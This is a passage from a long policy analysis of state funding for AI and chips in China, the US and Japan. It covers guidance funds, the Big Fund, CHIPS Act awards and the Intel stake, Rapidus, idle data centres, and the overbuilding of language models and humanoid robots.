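Many guidance funds have not chosen any firms. Of the 1,849 funds that Wei and colleagues counted at the end of 2021, only 26 per cent had raised their full target and only 34 per cent had made any investments. More than half of the active funds were in the eastern provinces. A private-equity executive told Wei and colleagues that a coastal government might secure up to 70 per cent of a fund's target, whereas some northern provinces put in no more than 10 per cent and left the managers to find the rest.

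Politics makes this worse, because an ambitious target shows Beijing that a local leader is enthusiastic, but the leader's successor gets no credit for filling someone else's fund and tends to start a new one. Official evaluations also give managers odd incentives. Under rules from 2018, half of a fund's score depended on policy goals, such as how much outside capital it drew in and whether that capital went to favoured sectors.

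The two percentages probably make the funds look less active than they were. More than 61 per cent of the funds were still raising money, and some had only just started. Wei and colleagues also relied on Zero2IPO's database, which has gaps, so an unrecorded investment looks the same as one that was never made. Beraja and colleagues filled many of those gaps with company registrations. Counting funds instead of yuan also gives a small county's idle fund the same weight as a national one.

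Even so, a study that starts from completed deals leaves out idle funds, so it overstates how well the whole system works. Some cities have begun to close these funds. In 2021 Shenzhen closed 19 inactive sub-funds and took back the 5.72 billion yuan it had promised them.

### Are shares better than grants?

Government funds could choose worse firms than private investors do and still improve on the grants they partly replaced. Branstetter and colleagues studied the grants that Chinese listed companies disclosed between 2007 and 2018. They estimated each company's productivity, meaning how much it sold given its labour, capital and materials, compared with others in its industry.

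A company that was 10 per cent more productive received about 0.5 per cent less in grants the following year, after accounting for size, profit and employment. Larger grants were followed by slightly lower productivity. Grants labelled for research and innovation had no detectable effect on productivity, or even on research spending. Companies employed slightly more people in the year they received a grant, but the effect partly reversed a year later.

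Brokers may be one reason the labels matter so little. Many firms pay a broker a share of the proceeds to find and apply for grants. According to the researchers' interviews, company managers may have only a vague idea of what a grant was meant to achieve. They can take the money and carry on with their existing plans.

All of these effects are small, and Branstetter and colleagues call their analysis largely descriptive. When they split the companies by type of owner, the link between low productivity and larger grants was statistically clear only for foreign-funded companies. So the evidence that officials favour worse companies is fairly weak, though it is much easier to defend the claim that they don't favour better ones. The data also cover only cash payments to listed companies, which leaves out most AI start-ups.

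*Picking 'winners' in China* (Howell, 2017) found that subsidies promoted innovation in higher-technology industries but reduced firms' economic performance. A government that cares more about catching up technologically than about profit might accept that tradeoff. Patent or software counts can therefore look good even when the money is being misallocated.

Cheng and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of equity and grants. After 2014, a city with 1 per cent higher subsidy intensity saw 0.08 per cent fewer new firms, but those firms had more registered capital. Granted patents and patent citations rose while patent applications did not, which suggests better inventions rather than more of them. The rise in granted patents disappears once the analysis allows for separate trends in each province, but the rise in citations remains, so citations are the main evidence that equity works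 better than grants.

Even that case doesn't prove that fund managers chose well. Grants shrank as equity grew, so the improvement could have come from cities no longer paying for poor patents.

A similar argument arose over Japan in the 1980s, when many Western observers credited its growth to officials who had picked the right industries. Beason and Weinstein (1996), whose work Branstetter and colleagues recount, later compared industries and found no relationship between government support and productivity growth. Some officials had tried to promote rising sectors, but others were propping up weak firms with good political connections.

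Israel's Yozma programme is closer in design to China's guidance funds. Wei and colleagues describe how the Israeli government invested through private venture capital instead of buying shares in technology companies itself, and concentrated on early-stage firms. In China, however, officials often keep a say in individual deals, and the 2018 evaluation rules make no allowance for the greater risk and longer timelines of early-stage investments.

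### The frontier is missing from the data

The studies suggest that government money in China reaches firms and places that private investors pass over, but nobody has shown that the results are worth the cost. SCCEI is also unsure whether the innovation justifies the spending.

The AI race depends on a much smaller group of firms. Only a few Chinese companies train models near the frontier, but Beraja and colleagues average over thousands of firms, most of which will never train such a model. A government could choose badly 9,600 times and still speed up AI a great deal if one of its remaining 23 choices became as important as DeepSeek. It could also back a thousand sound makers of factory cameras, which would score very well on every measure in these studies without advancing the frontier.

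The data in these studies stop in 2023, before the National AI fund invested in DeepSeek and Moonshot. Those deals don't fit the pattern of state funds backing firms with weak records. To find out whether state money improved the two companies' models, researchers would need to know how much computing power it paid for and how much the companies would have bought without it. None of the studies has data on either.

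## What have public chip programmes built, and what have they wasted?

Public money has helped China build a large chip industry, brought new plants to the United States and given Japan a company that hopes to mass-produce some of the world's most advanced chips. It also funded a Wuhan factory that closed without making any chips. AI processors are the most important product for the AI race, and China's leading designer of them still supplies only about 4% as much computing power as the American company Nvidia. A lack of money is probably not the main reason for that gap.

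### What the Big Fund helped to build

A chip plant, or fab, prints many copies of a circuit onto a silicon disc called a wafer, which workers then cut into separate chips. The industry labels each generation of manufacturing process with a length in nanometres, and smaller numbers mean denser, faster chips. China makes its best AI processors on 7-nanometre-class lines. Cars and household appliances mostly use chips of 28 nanometres and above.

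The first phase of the Big Fund invested in 23 companies between 2014 and 2018. According to Ebrahimi, who traced state investment in Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment, 67 per cent of the investment went to manufacturing, 17 per cent to design, 10 per cent to packaging and testing, and 6 per cent to equipment and materials. The second phase had announced 79 billion yuan of investments by March 2022, with 10 per cent for equipment and materials. That proved too little after the United States restricted sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, because Chinese fabs have struggled to replace that equipment.

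Some of the companies the fund backed did well. SMIC, which manufactures chips that other firms design, is China's largest foundry by a wide margin and made more than $2 billion in profit in 2022. YMTC, which the Big Fund helped to found in Wuhan in 2016, makes flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off. In *The Accomplishments and Contradictions of China’s Semiconductor Industrial Policy*, Ho (2025) places YMTC at the world frontier in flash memory. NAURA, in Beijing, has become China's largest maker of chipmaking equipment.

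Equipment makers relied heavily on the state. Ebrahimi estimates that they raised $6.27 billion in new equity in 2021, including $3.26 billion from the Big Fund and state-owned enterprises. In 2023 they raised only $2.86 billion, but the state's share had risen from about half to over 60 per cent. Grants and tax credits added another $0.5 billion that year. These figures are rough because many of the firms are private, and Ebrahimi filled in missing accounts using the averages of listed companies.

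Local governments produced some of the successes without much help from Beijing. Ho credits Hefei with CXMT, which is catching up in the memory chips that AI systems need, and Shenzhen with the equipment maker SiCarrier. Ebrahimi notes that SiCarrier, which Huawei has also invested in, had received no investment from the Big Fund.

China's clearest gains are in older chips. Ho reports that Chinese firms now hold a significant share of world capacity at 28 nanometres and above, and that their low prices threaten the profits of Western and East Asian competitors. The low prices benefit buyers, but some of the capacity may never earn back its cost. *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy*, a study by Boullenois, Black and Caruso (2026) for the US Chamber of Commerce, still lists high-end chips among China's main weaknesses.

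### How many AI chips China makes

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, against roughly 6 million for Nvidia. Its Ascend 950 has about a seventh of the computing speed of Nvidia's B300, and half that of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), an analysis from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines the production and speed figures and puts the total computing power of Huawei's 2026 output at roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's.

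Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, was more pessimistic about Huawei. It predicted that the best American chips would go from five times as powerful as Huawei's to 17 times as powerful by 2027, but it made that forecast before Huawei brought forward its plans in September 2026.

The number of wafers doesn't fully explain the low output. In 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres or better in 2026, and called this conservative. TMTPost's column *华为43%，寒武11%* puts Huawei's share of SMIC's advanced capacity at 43 per cent. That would give Huawei around 310,000 wafers a year, or one for every five AI chips, although a wafer has room for several dozen large processors. Huawei also uses these lines for phone chips, and many of the processors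 are probably faulty. Output may also be limited by a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI processors need and which the United States stopped selling to China in December 2024, in which case CXMT's progress could matter as much as SMIC's.

### The plant that never opened and the company that went bankrupt

Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing (HSMC) started in 2017 with plans to spend 128 billion yuan on a factory for 14-nanometre and later 7-nanometre chips. A district government in Wuhan held 10 per cent, and a private company whose owners had no record in chipmaking held the rest. The owners did hire Chiang Shang-yi, a former head of research at Taiwan's TSMC, the world's leading chip manufacturer, and they bought an advanced lithography machine from the Dutch supplier ASML. They then pledged the machine to a bank as security for a loan.

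In July 2020 the district government warned that the HSMC project was short of money and might stall. It took over the company that November, and the remaining staff lost their jobs a few months later. The Big Fund had never invested in HSMC, so professional investors in Beijing may have seen the problem that the district missed. The district had a stronger reason than those investors to ignore it, because an advanced fab would have transformed the local economy.

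Tsinghua Unigroup was a much larger failure and had better connections. Tsinghua University held a controlling stake in the company, which borrowed heavily to buy chip firms and was the main founder of YMTC. It defaulted on a bond in November 2020, with debts of about 200 billion yuan, and entered court-supervised restructuring in July 2021. A consortium led by two state-backed investment firms took it over the following year. The bankruptcy wiped out claims on the company, but YMTC, its most valuable plant, kept running throughout.

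In July 2022, China's anti-corruption agency began investigating Ding Wenwu, the president of the Big Fund, and Lu Jun, the former head of the company that managed its money. Zhao Weiguo, Unigroup's former chairman, came under investigation the same month. In May 2025, a court in Jilin province convicted Zhao of taking state property worth about 470 million yuan and sentenced him to death with a two-year reprieve. Chinese courts usually commute such sentences to life in prison.

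Theft on that scale is small compared with what Unigroup owed. Corruption could have cost far more if it led managers to buy the wrong companies, but those losses are hard to distinguish from the results of ordinary bad judgement. The investigations may also have slowed the Big Fund, which lost its president in the middle of 2022. Ebrahimi finds that the fund's investment in equipment makers fell from $0.65 billion in 2021 to $0.16 billion in 2022, but attributes the drop to the timing of deals arranged in advance.

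### Why support is spread thin

The central government wants a few national champions that can compete with foreign companies, but Ho explains that a city government wants its own complete supply chain. Shenzhen, for example, already has Huawei and many other chip buyers, but it is also trying to build up manufacturing to rival Beijing and Shanghai. Many cities therefore subsidise the same products, even when another part of China already makes them more cheaply.

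Chinese support also covers every stage of production, from design software and materials to the servers and cars that contain the chips. Most governments are more selective. The American programme focuses on manufacturing, where the country is weak, and Taiwan's focuses on design and packaging.

Ho sees advantages in the Chinese approach. Duplication forces firms to cut costs, gives buyers several suppliers to choose from, and lets the central government back whichever local firm does best. Subsidies for cars and servers create demand for chips, which allows chipmakers to expand and learn. But weak firms stay in business because a city covers their losses, and they sell cheaply and take customers and engineers from stronger firms. Central officials have repeatedly warned against this and encouraged mergers.

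Even state-owned investors don't seem to coordinate. Ebrahimi looked at whether state-owned enterprises bought into an equipment maker in the three months after the Big Fund did. Their share of investment fell after Big Fund purchases in two of the three years from 2021 to 2023, and rose in the other. At AMEC, a leading maker of etching machines, state-owned shareholders all moved in the same direction after only four of 11 changes in the Big Fund's stake. Three shareholders choosing at random would agree a quarter of the time, so four out of 11 is weak evidence of coordination. But a state company might take longer than three months to get a purchase approved.

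### The American programme and the Intel stake

The United States turned to chip subsidies partly because it was worried about the rise of China's chip industry and the concentration of production in risky parts of East Asia (Bown and Wang, 2024). Congress set aside $39 billion of the CHIPS and Science Act's funding for manufacturing. By January 2025 the Commerce Department had signed final awards worth more than $33 billion, most of it for Intel, TSMC, Samsung and the memory-chip maker Micron.

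Companies had to reach construction and production milestones to collect the money, so payments lagged well behind awards. Intel was awarded $7.9 billion for its commercial plants but had received only $2.2 billion by August 2025.

Some plants have started production, while others are years behind schedule. TSMC's first plant in Arizona began producing 4-nanometre chips in late 2024, and Intel started making its most advanced chips in Arizona in 2025. But Intel originally planned to open its first Ohio plant in 2025, and in February 2025 it announced that the plant would not be finished until at least 2030. Samsung pushed back its plant in Taylor, Texas, from 2024 to 2026 while it looked for customers.

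In August 2025 the US government took about 10 per cent of Intel's shares in return for releasing $8.9 billion in grants that the company had already won, mostly under the CHIPS Act. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) summarises court documents reported by WIRED. President Trump had called for the resignation of Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, earlier that month. A Commerce Department lawyer then told Intel's finance chief not to mistake the offer for a negotiation, and that he could not predict the consequences of a refusal. Board minutes record that the directors found the terms unattractive, but they approved the deal two days later.

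An Intel shareholder is suing the board and the Commerce Department over what the shareholder calls extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the directors negotiated and won better terms, including immediate release of the grants. The court will hear the case on 10 December 2026.

Since Intel had already won the grants, the stake brought it little or no extra public money. The bigger change was that Intel could now collect $5.7 billion without meeting the milestones in its original agreement. The government gave up leverage over whether Intel builds its plants, and received shares whose value depends on the whole company. Having the government as an owner may still help Intel win business, and the Commerce lawyer told the company to take that into account. Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel the following month, though nobody has shown that the government's stake was the reason.

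In July 2026 the Commerce Department signed letters of intent to give seven more companies a combined $874 million in exchange for minority stakes, including up to $300 million for the chipmaker GlobalFoundries, according to *Commerce Department quietly announces 7 new equity stakes in private companies* (Nazzaro, 2026). Todd Young, a Republican senator who drafted the foundation of the CHIPS Act, had objected to the Intel deal, arguing that the law was never intended for the government to own large parts of companies.

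### Japan's bet on one company

Japan has put far more of its money into a single new firm. Eight large companies, including Toyota and Sony, founded Rapidus in 2022 to make 2-nanometre chips in Hokkaido using technology from IBM. They initially contributed 7.3 billion yen. TechNews' *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資* (2026) reports that the government had provided 2.6 trillion yen by June 2026, more than 350 times the companies' initial contribution.

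The government also plans around 300 billion yen of subsidies for fiscal 2027, according to Argus Media's *Japan adds funding for Rapidus semiconductor project* (2026). In October the industry ministry disclosed plans to buy another 400 billion yen of shares over three years. Tuoi Tre News' *Japan govt to invest 400bn yen more in Rapidus* (2026) explains that more equity would make commercial banks more willing to lend to Rapidus. If all of this goes ahead, state support will reach about 3.3 trillion yen, close to half of the 7 trillion yen that Rapidus now expects to need. Kyodo News (2025) reports that this estimate has risen from about 5 trillion yen.

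Rapidus has extreme ultraviolet lithography, the most advanced method of printing circuits, working at its plant and has produced a 2-nanometre prototype. It aims to start mass production in fiscal 2027, which ends in March 2028. But in July 2026 it had only about 60 potential customers, and none had committed to large volumes (James, 2026, *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*). Chip designers have good reason to hesitate, because moving a design to a new foundry is expensive and TSMC already makes 2-nanometre chips reliably.

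Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Rapidus 631.5 B. Yen in Additional Aid* (2026) reports that the industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, has promised to spare no effort to make the Rapidus plan succeed. It is hard to see what result would lead the government to stop funding it. The firms backed by China's local funds at least have competitors that can expose their weaknesses, but Japan has no second company to compare with Rapidus.

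### Chips get cheaper with practice

Economists treat chips as a special case because the cost of making them falls with experience. When a plant starts a new process, many of its chips are faulty. Engineers find the causes one at a time, so the cost per working chip drops as the plant produces more. A company that starts late therefore has higher costs, sells less and learns more slowly. Governments often argue that a temporary subsidy could keep such a company going until its costs fall.

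In *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026) measured how foundries' costs fall with experience, using 17,089 survey responses from companies that bought wafers between 2004 and 2019. They assume that a foundry's cost is proportional to its experience raised to the power −0.36, so doubling experience cuts the cost by about 22 per cent.

The estimated saving depends heavily on what counts as experience. In the economists' estimates, a foundry learns 18 per cent as much from its own wafer of another chip generation as from its own wafer of the same generation, and 14 per cent as much from a foreign foundry's wafer of the same generation. But foreign foundries together make so many wafers that they often contribute more to a foundry's learning than its own production does. When the economists left out foreign production and other chip generations,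 the estimated saving from a doubling of experience fell to 4.5 per cent.

Suppose a Chinese foundry has made 1 million wafers of one generation and 5 million of others, while foundries abroad have made 20 million of the same generation. The 5 million count as 0.9 million and the 20 million as 2.8 million, so the foundry's total experience is 4.7 million wafers. A subsidy that pays for another million wafers of that generation raises the total to 5.7 million and lowers costs by about 7 per cent. That saving is useful but much smaller than the 22 per cent from doubling total experience, because the subsidy doubles only the foundry's own production of that generation.

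If the foundry could learn nothing from abroad, its experience would be only 1.9 million wafers and its costs would be about 39 per cent higher than those of an unsubsidised foundry with access to foreign knowledge. The subsidy would cut its costs by 14 per cent, which would still leave them about 19 per cent higher.

Chipmaking knowledge spreads between countries through suppliers such as ASML that work with many foundries, chip designers that place orders in several countries, licences, and engineers who change jobs. Companies and governments can block most of these routes. Goldberg and colleagues found no country outside the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. They think this dependence explains why China has struggled to reach the frontier with policies similar to those of Korea and Taiwan, which had better access to foreign technology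 as American allies.

Learning from experience does not by itself justify a subsidy. A company that keeps all the benefits of its experience already has reason to sell cheaply at first and earn the money back later. TSMC seems to do so, since the model implies that Taiwanese chips would cost about 9 per cent more if their makers ignored future learning. The case for subsidies is stronger when other firms also learn from that experience, but then some of the benefit that taxpayers paid for goes abroad. If several countries subsidise at once, they might lower prices worldwide and reduce dependence on Taiwan, or support inefficient plants that never catch up. Goldberg and colleagues have not yet estimated which is more likely.

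Their estimates also have weaknesses. They infer foreign learning mainly from the fact that countries entering a chip generation late charged lower prices from the start. They can't rule out that China charged less because it subsidised the first years of production, though other late entrants show the same pattern. The data leave out memory chips, so they cover neither YMTC nor CXMT, and they end before the United States imposed its broad controls.

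The same model gives a rough estimate of which governments subsidise most. After accounting for wages, quality and experience, production cost 6.8 per cent less in Japan than in Taiwan, 6.6 per cent less in Korea, 6.3 per cent less in China and 4.3 per cent less in the United States. If those unexplained differences come from subsidies, China was not exceptional. But the estimate covers support that lowers running costs, so it could easily miss cheap equity from the Big Fund, and it averages over years when much of that money had not yet arrived.

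### What would have happened without the money?

Some historical evidence supports subsidies. The Taiwanese government established TSMC in 1987, and Goldberg and colleagues report that every successful latecomer they know of used aggressive industrial policy early on. This does not prove that the policy caused the success, because a list of successful latecomers leaves out governments that spent heavily and failed.

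In the United States, companies had planned some of the plants before Congress passed the CHIPS Act. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020, and Intel announced its Ohio site in January 2022. They may have been counting on subsidies, but TSMC's $6.6 billion grant was about a tenth of the $65 billion it then planned to spend in Arizona. The grants probably led companies to build larger plants or build them sooner, and some of the money went to shareholders. The Bush Center's *The Do's and Don'ts of industrial policy* accepts that American intervention can help the chip industry grow, but argues that it costs much more than most people realise.

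Rapidus is a much clearer case. No private investor was going to spend trillions of yen on a Japanese foundry with no customers, so almost none of its activity would have happened without public money. The same lack of private interest makes it one of the projects most likely to end as a misallocation of capital.

China's programme is the hardest to judge, because export controls changed the market while the state was investing in it. The controls cut Chinese manufacturers off from the best equipment, but they also helped Chinese chip designers by removing their strongest competitor. Even after Washington allowed some sales, Beijing protected those designers further by telling Chinese companies to limit Nvidia purchases to their overseas operations, according to the newsletter AI Central. In April 2026 the US commerce secretary said that Nvidia had earned nothing from selling its H200 chip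 in China.

Deng (2026) reports in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* that Huawei and its rival Cambricon are now set to dominate the market for AI servers. Their sales are poor evidence that the Big Fund chose well, because with Nvidia gone, Chinese customers would be buying domestic chips even if the state had never bought shares in any chipmaker.

The shortage of fabs also limits what further investment in chip designers can achieve. Fifteen Chinese AI chip companies are competing for SMIC's 7-nanometre capacity, according to *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026). If a state fund finances a sixteenth, that company can get wafers only by taking them from the others, so China gets no additional chips.

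Money for manufacturing can still raise output. SMIC plans to double its 7-nanometre capacity in 2026, using older lithography machines that American officials had thought inadequate for such chips. It would need better machines to make much denser chips, and Somala and Bye don't expect China to produce such machines itself until after 2030.

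## Has state money overbuilt data centres, AI models and robots?

Local governments in China have paid for many data centres that AI companies don't want to use, even though the country is short of computing power. State encouragement has also helped draw more than 150 firms into making humanoid robots. Language models are a weaker example of state overbuilding, because large technology companies paid for many of them.

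### How ten cities build for a market of three

The process usually starts when Beijing names a priority. The *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*, published in 2023 by the industry ministry (MIIT) and other central bodies, set computing targets for each year to 2025. Wang writes that after such a signal, provincial and city governments tend to redirect their guidance funds to show that they are in line with Beijing, private venture firms move into the same field because it looks safe, and founders start companies where the money is.

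Local officials have little reason to ask who will use a new data centre. Their targets are for the amount invested, the number of server racks and the theoretical speed of the chips, according to Huxiu's *全国500座智算中心* (2026). The targets don't include the price of an hour on a chip or the cost of running a model, which AI companies care about.

The industries that Chinese cities named in their plans for 2026 to 2030 overlap heavily, according to a count in the same article. Of 293 cities, 119 named AI and 113 named chips. The most popular choice, named by 257, was the "low-altitude economy" of drones and small aircraft. Naming an industry in a plan costs a city nothing, though, so many of them may never build much.

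To see why this can go wrong, suppose a robot plant costs 4 billion yuan, lasts ten years and can make 10,000 robots a year. Each robot then has to sell for 100,000 yuan to cover 40,000 yuan for the plant and 60,000 yuan for parts, labour and power. If buyers want 30,000 robots a year at that price, three plants can cover their costs.

Now suppose ten cities build one plant each. The construction money is already spent, so every owner would rather sell at any price above 60,000 yuan than let the plant stand idle. Competition pushes the price down to about that level. At that price, buyers want 50,000 robots a year, but the plants can make 100,000, so half the capacity is idle. The investors never recover their 40 billion yuan.

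Buyers do gain from this. Each year they save 40,000 yuan on each of the 30,000 robots they would have bought anyway, and perhaps half as much on each of the other 20,000. That comes to 16 billion yuan over ten years. The net loss from building ten plants instead of three is therefore 24 billion yuan. China's loss is larger if some of the buyers are foreign.

Each city's decision can still make sense on its own. Suppose a city pays 1 billion yuan towards a plant, outside investors pay the rest, and the city values the jobs and taxes from a lasting plant at 5 billion. If three of the ten plants will survive and every city has an equal chance, the expected benefit is 1.5 billion yuan. This is more than the city pays, so it can expect to gain on average even when it knows that nine others are building.

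If loss-making robot plants closed quickly, prices would recover and the surviving plants could cover their costs. But a city that has invested in a plant may pay to keep it open, which lets the owner sell robots for less than they cost to make. In China this is called involution (*neijuan*), competition among many similar firms that drives returns towards zero.

### The data centre boom

Developers proposed more than 500 data centre projects in China during the boom that followed ChatGPT, according to a widely repeated figure. Wang dates the proposals to 2023 and 2024, and Sixth Tone's *Can China’s Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?* dates them to between late 2023 and early 2024. *China's AI data center boom goes bust* attributes the count to KZ Consulting, which reportedly found more than 500 proposals in 2023 alone. At least 150 projects were reportedly running by late 2024.

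Beijing's "Eastern Data, Western Computing" programme aimed to place data centres in western provinces with cheap power and have them serve customers in the east. Wang notes, however, that many of the 500 proposed projects were not in the west.

Chinese media and MIT Technology Review had reported on unused data centres before Reuters published an investigation in July 2025 (carried by Malay Mail, 2025). Four unnamed sources told Reuters that the centres were using around 20 to 30 per cent of their capacity. Reuters also found that more than 100 projects had been cancelled over the previous 18 months, compared with 11 in 2023.

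In the procurement documents that Reuters reviewed, state investment in these centres rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024. That is still small for this industry. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together made $20 billion of capital investments in the second quarter of 2026 alone (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, 2026). But the state probably had more influence than its own purchases suggest. A project manager at a server company told Reuters that investors and local governments built without looking at real demand because they expected public bodies and state-owned firms to become customers.

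### How empty are they in 2026?

By June 2026 China had more than 500 AI computing centres in operation and nearly 400 more planned or under construction. Huxiu's *警惕算力泡沫* (2026) collects several of the better estimates of their use that are now available. These estimates look similar but measure different things.

| Who made the estimate | Use | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Four sources quoted by Reuters, 2025 | 20–30% | Not specified |
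| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, for 2025 | 36.8% | Hours of chip time used, out of the hours available |
| Inspur's AI research institute | About 30% | Average use of computing power |
| Tencent Cloud, 2026 | Under 30% | Work done, compared with the chips' rated speed |

Zhang Jin of Tencent Cloud attributed the last figure to chips being only half loaded on average and running at about 60 per cent of their rated efficiency, which gives 30 per cent overall. The loss of efficiency has nothing to do with overbuilding, because chips in any large cluster spend some of their time waiting for data from other chips or recovering from faults. Headlines that 70 per cent of China's computing power is idle are therefore exaggerated, and a figure between half and two-thirds is closer.

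A JPMorgan report mentions an even higher estimate, that up to 80 per cent of Chinese data centres may be idle. *中国算力过剩是个伪命题* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 观察者网, objects that this figure lumps AI centres together with ordinary web hosting, cloud services and supercomputers. It accepts, however, that many new local AI centres have few customers.

Utilisation also varies widely between operators. *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”* (郭, 2026), an analysis by a researcher at the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, finds that the idle capacity belongs mostly to local state-owned computing companies, traditional data centres and small operators. Among medium-sized centres, which have around a thousand chips, the best use 60 to 85 per cent of their capacity, but most that are state-owned or in the west use only 25 to 45 per cent. State ownership alone can't be the problem, since the three state telecoms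 companies are profitable overall, and China Mobile's revenue from AI computing grew by 130 per cent in the first half of 2026.

Alibaba's chief executive says that almost none of the company's chips are idle. One leading model developer stopped taking new subscribers because it was running out of computing power, according to Economic Daily's *“算力荒”“算力躺”并存怎么破* (2026). A Tencent executive told a conference that demand is growing three times as fast as supply, according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026).

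AI companies can't simply move into the empty centres, partly because of distance. The west has 33 per cent of China's AI computing capacity but about 11 per cent of demand, while the east has 56 per cent of capacity and 74 per cent of demand. 郭 reports that signals from some regions take up to 100 milliseconds to reach Shanghai, far too long for uses such as self-driving cars. The delay matters much less for training a model, which can take weeks, but training needs large clusters of fast chips that few local centres have.

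The chips are often the bigger obstacle. Centres with Nvidia or Huawei chips are nearly full, while those with lesser-known brands are mostly idle because customers would have to rewrite their software and might not get it to work well. Operators may lack the skills to help. Economic Daily describes projects whose own staff could not use the chips effectively until the manufacturer's engineers came to work on site and raised use to over 80 per cent.

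China's total computing capacity is therefore probably not too large. 郭 cites an estimate of 2,577 exaflops for this year's demand for high-end AI computing, against a total supply of 2,185 in June. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second. Supply would fall short even if customers could use every chip. But a local centre is still overbuilt if it can't sell its computing power at a price that covers its cost, even when companies elsewhere badly need better chips.

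### A hundred models and 150 robot makers

China had at least 130 large language models by mid-2023, about 40 per cent of the world's total, according to the brokerage CLSA, which Reuters quoted that September. Wang describes many of the models as nearly identical, and the Chinese press called the contest the "hundred-model war".

Sixth Tone, citing the Economic Observer, reports that 144 companies registered with the internet regulator in 2024 to develop language models, but only 10 per cent were still investing in large-scale training by the time DeepSeek had shown how cheaply it could be done. The rest mostly adapt existing models for their own products. Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, who had a commercial interest in seeing fewer rivals, called the war "a significant waste of resources, particularly computing power".

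State funds are hard to blame for much of this waste. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance could pay for their own models, and DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. The National AI fund bought its shares in DeepSeek and Moonshot only after the rush to build models. Beijing had made AI a national priority years earlier, which surely encouraged some of the smaller entrants, but American companies, which had no five-year plan to follow, also rushed to build language models after ChatGPT.

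The humanoid robot boom has followed official signals more closely. In November 2023 the industry ministry published guidelines that called humanoid robots a potentially disruptive technology. Provinces and cities soon issued their own plans and set up special funds. In November 2025 the NDRC said China had more than 150 manufacturers and warned about companies making very similar robots.

Wang reports that start-ups making robots and similar machines raised about 50 billion yuan in 610 funding rounds in the first nine months of 2025. Secondary share sales reportedly valued Unitree at more than 15 billion yuan after its robots danced in a televised New Year gala. The company later filed for a stock-market listing at a target value of 42 billion yuan.

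But the number of manufacturers doesn't show how many robots they can build. An average round of 82 million yuan might pay for a team of engineers and some prototypes, but not for a large factory. If nobody yet knows what a good humanoid robot looks like, 150 attempts could be a reasonable way to find out. Cities would be overbuilding if they kept most of those firms in business after buyers had chosen, or paid for mass production before there were buyers.

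### What earlier rushes cost

Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2019), in *China's Industrial Policy*, measured the effects of a similar rush in shipbuilding. In the 2000s, Beijing set out to make China the world's largest shipbuilder, and local governments helped new shipyards with cheap land, loans and quick licences. The economists used data on shipyards worldwide to model when owners open, expand or close a yard, and then estimated what would have happened without the subsidies.

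China's shipbuilding subsidies greatly increased investment and the country's share of the world market, but the Chinese yards' lifetime profits rose by only about 18 yuan for every 100 yuan of support. Subsidies for opening new yards wasted the most, because they attracted many inefficient firms, and yards often stood idle when orders fell. Subsidies for production and for expanding existing yards worked better, at least for a government that wanted market share. The 18 yuan excludes the benefit to shipping companies that bought cheaper ships, but many of those companies were foreign.

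In shipbuilding, state support worked better when it helped existing firms expand than when it helped new firms enter the market. This is a bad sign for local AI funds, since a fund that helps start a city's own computing centre or robot maker is supporting a new entrant. The Big Fund's later investments in SMIC look more like support for expansion.

In *Industrial Policy in China*, Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao (2025) of the International Monetary Fund estimate that subsidies, tax breaks, cheap loans and cheap land across China's economy cost about 4 per cent of GDP a year. By their estimate, the resulting misallocation means that China produces 1.2 per cent less from the same workers and capital. A country could easily decide that a lead in an important technology is worth that annual loss. The estimate measures how well the economy uses existing resources, so it would mostly leave out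 any new technology that the subsidies produced.

Defenders of Chinese industrial policy prefer to cite electric cars. Wang reports that about 500 ventures appeared between 2015 and 2019, helped by subsidies, tax breaks and easy local production licences. Roughly 400 closed after the government began to phase out the subsidies and competition increased in 2020. Analysts expect only 15 of the remaining 129 electric and hybrid brands to be financially viable by 2030. Yet in 2025 BYD sold 2.26 million battery-electric cars, 38 per cent more than Tesla, and exported more than a million vehicles.

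Wang thinks the price wars made the survivors very competitive abroad. That may well be true, but BYD, China's strongest car maker, predates the rush. It was founded in 1995 and had been making cars since 2003. To prove that overbuilding made it so strong, one would have to show that it would have done worse against 50 competitors than against 500. It is quite possible that subsidies to car buyers, which also helped BYD, would have been enough without the overbuilding.

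### The case for overbuilding

Wang accepts that the system wastes capital, but argues that it does what Beijing wants. Price wars ruin investors, but they also give customers cheap technology, force companies to improve their products quickly and build up networks of suppliers. When the home market is full, the surviving companies have to look for customers abroad, where their low costs give them an advantage. On this view, the ten robot plants are justified because China ends up with cheap robots and two or three companies that can sell them anywhere.

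Good evidence shows that AI has become cheaper. Wang reports that the hundred-model war cut the price of using Chinese models by more than 90 per cent. Customers of China's public clouds processed 536.7 trillion tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) in the first half of 2025, nearly five times as many as in all of 2024. Some of this would have happened anyway, since prices for a given quality of model also fell steeply outside China.

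Chinese models have also found users abroad. In February 2026 they processed more tokens than American models for the first time on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies. The following month they made up about 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. These figures are weaker evidence of foreign sales than car exports are. A developer who downloads a model for free may never pay its maker, and many large customers buy directly from American companies rather than through OpenRouter.

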